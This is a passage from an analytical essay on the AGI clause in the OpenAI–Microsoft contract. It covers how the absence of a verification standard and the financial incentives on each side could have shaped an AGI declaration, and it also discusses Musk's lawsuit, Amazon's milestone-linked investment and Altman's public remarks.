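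The panel lacked a standard, so even impartial members who agreed on all the facts could have voted differently. Suppose they had to apply the Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work". In this invented example, office work accounts for 60 percent of wages but only 45 percent of working hours. The system outperforms people at 90 percent of office work, measured by either pay or time, but can't do any physical work. A member who measures work by wages finds that the system covers 54 percent of it (0.9 × 60) and votes to verify. A member who measures by hours gets 40.5 percent (0.9 × 45) and votes against.

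Testing raises the same difficulty, as a case from after the clause ended shows. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the newly released GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He named no test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) then compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A fair-minded panel could defend either setup, and if the pass mark were 80 percent, that choice would decide the outcome. The companies could have settled such questions beforehand by adopting a published test of ability, such as the ten-part score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

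OpenAI and Microsoft may have settled the criteria for AGI privately. Their joint statement of February 2026, which Willison quotes, mentions a contractual definition, so The Decoder's claim that the companies had no shared definition is probably wrong, although outsiders couldn't tell how precise the contractual one was. If it was detailed, the panel could have resolved a dispute between the two companies, and companies don't normally have to publish their contracts.

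Even then, the complaint about a public standard would still apply, because AGI is also the subject of OpenAI's public mission. Many people would have taken a verdict from independent experts as a scientific finding without being able to check it. Some evidence suggests that people at OpenAI saw a drawback to clearer public measures. Fortune mentions a WIRED report on an internal debate over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. That debate came before the companies announced the panel, so it can't explain why they kept the panel's criteria private.

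## Who gained from declaring AGI early or late

The vague definition of AGI mattered because, until April 2026, a declaration by OpenAI could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars. Each rewrite of the contract changed how much each company stood to gain or lose.

### What a declaration was worth

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring AGI. OpenAI could then have sold those models itself, licensed them to one of Microsoft's rivals or kept them off the market. An earlier declaration would have been worse for Microsoft, which would have paid for years of research and received only the models that came before the most valuable one.

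Microsoft would probably have kept the older models, though, so a declaration threatened its future products more than the ones it was already selling. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft could carry on even if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Elon Musk's lawyers, Chu, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), quoted Nadella in their *Complaint* against OpenAI.

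The profit test of 2023 made an early declaration less dangerous to Microsoft, at least if both tests had to be met. It also gave the companies odd incentives. To end Microsoft's access, OpenAI would have had to argue that its system could earn about $100 billion, and Microsoft would have wanted to argue that it couldn't, even while selling the technology to its own customers.

From October 2025, OpenAI's most obvious gain from declaring AGI early would have been keeping the revenue it shared with Microsoft. It was sending Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, and Reuters noted in *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* that this share would essentially disappear if AGI arrived. OpenAI would also have been free to sell access to its models through other cloud companies. Microsoft was better protected than before because it kept its licence through 2032. OpenAI had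 also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, according to GeekWire, and the announced terms did not make that purchase depend on AGI.

A declaration of AGI would have benefited Microsoft slightly by lifting the compute thresholds on models it built with OpenAI's intellectual property, but this was probably worth less to Microsoft than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

The April 2026 terms removed nearly all of these stakes. Neither the revenue share nor Microsoft's licence depends on AGI any longer.

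### Why OpenAI might have waited

Declaring AGI early was not obviously in OpenAI's interest, because the company depended on Microsoft for money and computing power for most of the clause's life. Musk's lawyers, who were making a case against OpenAI, wrote that in November 2023 Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised, and that OpenAI could not have operated without Microsoft's cloud. A declaration that ended Microsoft's access to new models would have given Microsoft less reason to pay for them.

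OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to the restructuring it completed in October 2025, and declaring AGI during the negotiations would have antagonized Microsoft. Microsoft could ask for changes to the AGI clause in exchange for its consent.

A disputed declaration would probably have ended in court. Reuters compares the AGI clause with early catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a disaster. After a hurricane in 2008, vague wording in one such bond led to a five-year legal fight over what it covered. During a similar fight over AGI, customers and investors would not have known which company could sell OpenAI's newest models.

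OpenAI also had to consider Musk's lawsuit. From February 2024 he was asking a court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI. If OpenAI had declared a somewhat better model to be AGI, his lawyers could have asked why GPT-4 didn't qualify.

In January 2025, when rumors spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, Altman wrote that the company was not about to deploy it, "nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft could also have quoted this against any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made soon afterwards.

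### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations could balance out under the October 2025 terms. Its figures are invented, except for the 20 percent revenue share, which comes from press reports.

Suppose OpenAI makes $30 billion a year, all of it from the system it wants to call AGI. It can declare AGI now or wait two years, when nobody would dispute the claim. Its share payments are $6 billion a year, so declaring now saves $12 billion if the declaration stands. A dispute with Microsoft costs OpenAI $3 billion whoever wins. If *p* is the probability that the declaration stands, OpenAI's expected gain in billions of dollars is:

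12*p* − 3

OpenAI can expect to gain $1.8 billion by declaring AGI early if it has a 40% chance of winning the dispute, and to lose the same amount if its chance is 10%. It breaks even at 25%, so it could rationally declare AGI while believing that it would probably lose.

The clause could also be valuable to OpenAI without a declaration. Suppose the dispute would cost Microsoft $3 billion as well, and both companies put *p* at 0.4. Microsoft then expects to lose $7.8 billion if OpenAI declares AGI (0.4 × 12, plus 3). Any concession worth more than $1.8 billion to OpenAI and costing Microsoft less than $7.8 billion would leave both better off than a dispute. If both put *p* at 0.1, OpenAI would expect to lose money by declaring AGI, so Microsoft could ignore the threat.

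A vague definition may lead the companies to disagree about *p*. If OpenAI thinks *p* is 0.7, it expects to gain $5.4 billion from a dispute and won't settle for less. If Microsoft thinks *p* is 0.1, it expects to lose only $4.2 billion and won't pay more. The resulting dispute costs them a combined $6 billion, although a clearer definition might have brought their estimates close enough for them to settle.

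Under the April 2026 terms, an early declaration saves OpenAI nothing, whatever the value of *p*.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Delayed payments.** The October terms spread OpenAI's payments over a longer period. If verification would have cancelled payments that OpenAI already owed but had not yet made, declaring early would have saved more than $12 billion. If those payments remained due, the saving would have come later and been worth less in today's money.
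- **Microsoft's shares.** Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring. If OpenAI saved $12 billion, Microsoft's stake might gain up to $3.2 billion in value, which would offset part of its loss.
- **Other business.** The example ignores what OpenAI could have earned by selling through other clouds, and what it would have lost if Microsoft had become a less willing partner.

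### Evidence that OpenAI used the clause in bargaining

The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI executives saw the clause as a way to get a better contract with Microsoft. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed invoking the clause over an AI coding agent, a system that writes and tests software with little supervision.

The coding agent would have been a weak candidate under the Charter definition. Programming isn't most economically valuable work, and a system that outperforms every programmer might be useless at nursing or running a warehouse. The agent might have had a better chance under the profit test, since companies pay a lot for software. If the report is right, people at OpenAI were at least willing to consider a claim that many researchers would have rejected, which is what critics of the clause feared.

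However, both newspapers relied on unnamed people. Anyone close enough to know about the negotiations may have wanted to influence them, and a story that OpenAI was thinking of declaring AGI would have put pressure on Microsoft. The reports fit the incentives and each other, so it seems likely that OpenAI saw the clause as leverage. There is much less evidence that OpenAI came close to declaring AGI, and no public document shows it preparing to do so.

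In June 2025, WIRED described an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which it had seen in a version dated September 2024. The paper set out a scale of increasingly capable AI instead of a single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term was too vague and too binary. It placed many of OpenAI's models at Level 1, meaning they could use language fluently and do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. Some were approaching Level 2, which covers more complex tasks, including ones that might take a trained expert an hour.

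These ratings could have hurt OpenAI in a dispute with Microsoft. If OpenAI had published them and declared AGI a few months later, Microsoft could have asked how a system had risen so quickly from the bottom of OpenAI's own scale. WIRED's sources said the Microsoft deal was one reason the company held the paper back. OpenAI denied on the record that it had withheld the ideas to protect the partnership, and said the paper was an early attempt at classification, not scientific research.

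Altman's public comments give the denial some support. In an interview published on January 5, 2025, he discussed the five levels openly and said they were meant to give "some more specific grounding" than asking whether a system was AGI (quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). A company trying to hide the idea of a scale is unlikely to have let its chief executive promote it.

But Altman also said that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", which left OpenAI free to choose any level. The paper's ratings and detailed descriptions would have restricted that choice. The WIRED report establishes that the paper existed, but only unnamed sources explain why OpenAI didn't publish the ratings and descriptions, so the motive is uncertain.

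### Musk's request to the court

Musk wanted a declaration of AGI that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft was willing to make. His lawyers asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. They asked for the same ruling on Q*, a secretive OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, and on other models in development.

Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's board would never itself decide that the company had reached AGI. After Altman returned in November 2023, most of the directors who had fired him left, and Microsoft gained an observer's seat. The lawyers called the new board "captured, conflicted, and compliant" and claimed that it had "every reason to delay" such a finding.

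Unlike the concern that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon, the concern that it would declare AGI too late depends on the board serving Microsoft's interests. By late 2024, if The New York Times was right, OpenAI's executives were instead looking for ways to use the clause against Microsoft. The two accounts may describe different stages of the relationship. OpenAI had more to fear from Microsoft in early 2024, when it had fewer other sources of money and computing power.

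Musk had a commercial interest in a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI. His company xAI competes directly with OpenAI, as Field notes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, and the ruling would have disrupted OpenAI's most important source of income, but Musk's lawyers said that he would give any damages to charity.

The evidence for the request was also thin. Musk's lawyers relied on the remark by Microsoft scientists about GPT-4 and on the model's high scores in professional exams, neither of which shows that GPT-4 met the Charter definition. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the court ruled on the question, and sued again in federal court that August. Field's list of claims from the 2026 trial includes breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, but none that directly required the jury to decide whether a model was AGI.

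### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March. Shortly before the announcement, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the rest might depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. The companies were still negotiating then, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard.

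The signed agreement had the structure they described, but Amazon has not confirmed that the agreement mentioned AGI. Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time. It had to buy them if OpenAI went public or met certain milestones, which Amazon redacted from the version it filed with regulators. The obligation would have expired at the end of 2028.

According to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), the Financial Times identified the hidden milestone as AGI. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a later Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, calls it a major breakthrough in AI technology, which could mean AGI or something else.

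Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". This doesn't rule out an AGI milestone in the Amazon deal, though GeekWire thought it signaled that there wasn't one. Altman was talking about agreements that end with AGI, whereas the reported condition would have made Amazon pay more once OpenAI achieved it.

If the milestone in Amazon's contract was AGI, OpenAI had a second large reason to declare it early between February and April 2026. Reaching AGI could have both ended the payments to Microsoft and obliged Amazon to buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares. The $35 billion would not have been pure gain, because OpenAI would have had to give up the shares in return. Amazon's contract may also have defined AGI differently or let someone else decide whether it had been reached.

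Amazon paid without waiting for either condition. It invested $13.7 billion of the remaining commitment in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which summarizes Amazon's quarterly report of July 31. 金融界 says that OpenAI had met neither milestone and, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April, which allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amazon seems to have cared more about Microsoft's permission than about any judgment on AGI.

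### Altman's "we built AGI"

Reuters quotes Altman as saying "we built AGI" in a podcast in late 2025, which sounds like a claim to have met the condition in the Microsoft contract. His wording mattered financially because the panel terms were in force at the time, and a formal declaration could have started the process for ending the revenue share.

The longer quotation in Windows Central gives a different impression. He had just proposed that everyone agree AGI had already gone by, so that they could talk about superintelligence instead. He then said "okay, fine, we built AGIs" and described a "fuzzy period" in which some people thought OpenAI had built AGI and others did not.

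The remark is closer to conceding a point to move the conversation on than to a hypothetical, because he doesn't say "if". He was suggesting what people should agree to say, and Reuters made the remark sound firmer by leaving out the proposal. It would have been poor evidence of a declaration, though Microsoft's lawyers might reasonably have wanted him to stop discussing the subject.

### Levy's defence of the clause

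The journalist Steven Levy defended the clause in WIRED in 2025. He argued that, whatever its faults, it required a usable definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and would eventually have to decide whether a particular system qualified, even if others in the industry went years without agreeing on what AGI was.

Levy was right about the pressure to define AGI, but the companies never produced a definition that outsiders could use. The money at stake made a definition necessary, but it also gave each company a reason to prefer one that suited it, or to keep the wording vague enough to argue about later.

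Other industries have handled this better. Reuters points out that after early disputes, catastrophe bonds moved towards triggers that anyone can measure, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy the makers of experimental drugs often tie later payments to whether regulators approve a drug by a certain date. A published test of ability would have been an imperfect measure of AGI, but with an agreed pass mark both companies would have known whether a system met the contract's definition.

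OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI trigger from their contract. This ended OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI early to escape its payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's incentive to resist. It also ended the only known arrangement under which OpenAI would have had to defend such a declaration before independent experts. When Greg Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that he thought "we're there", Microsoft had no contractual reason to question the claim.
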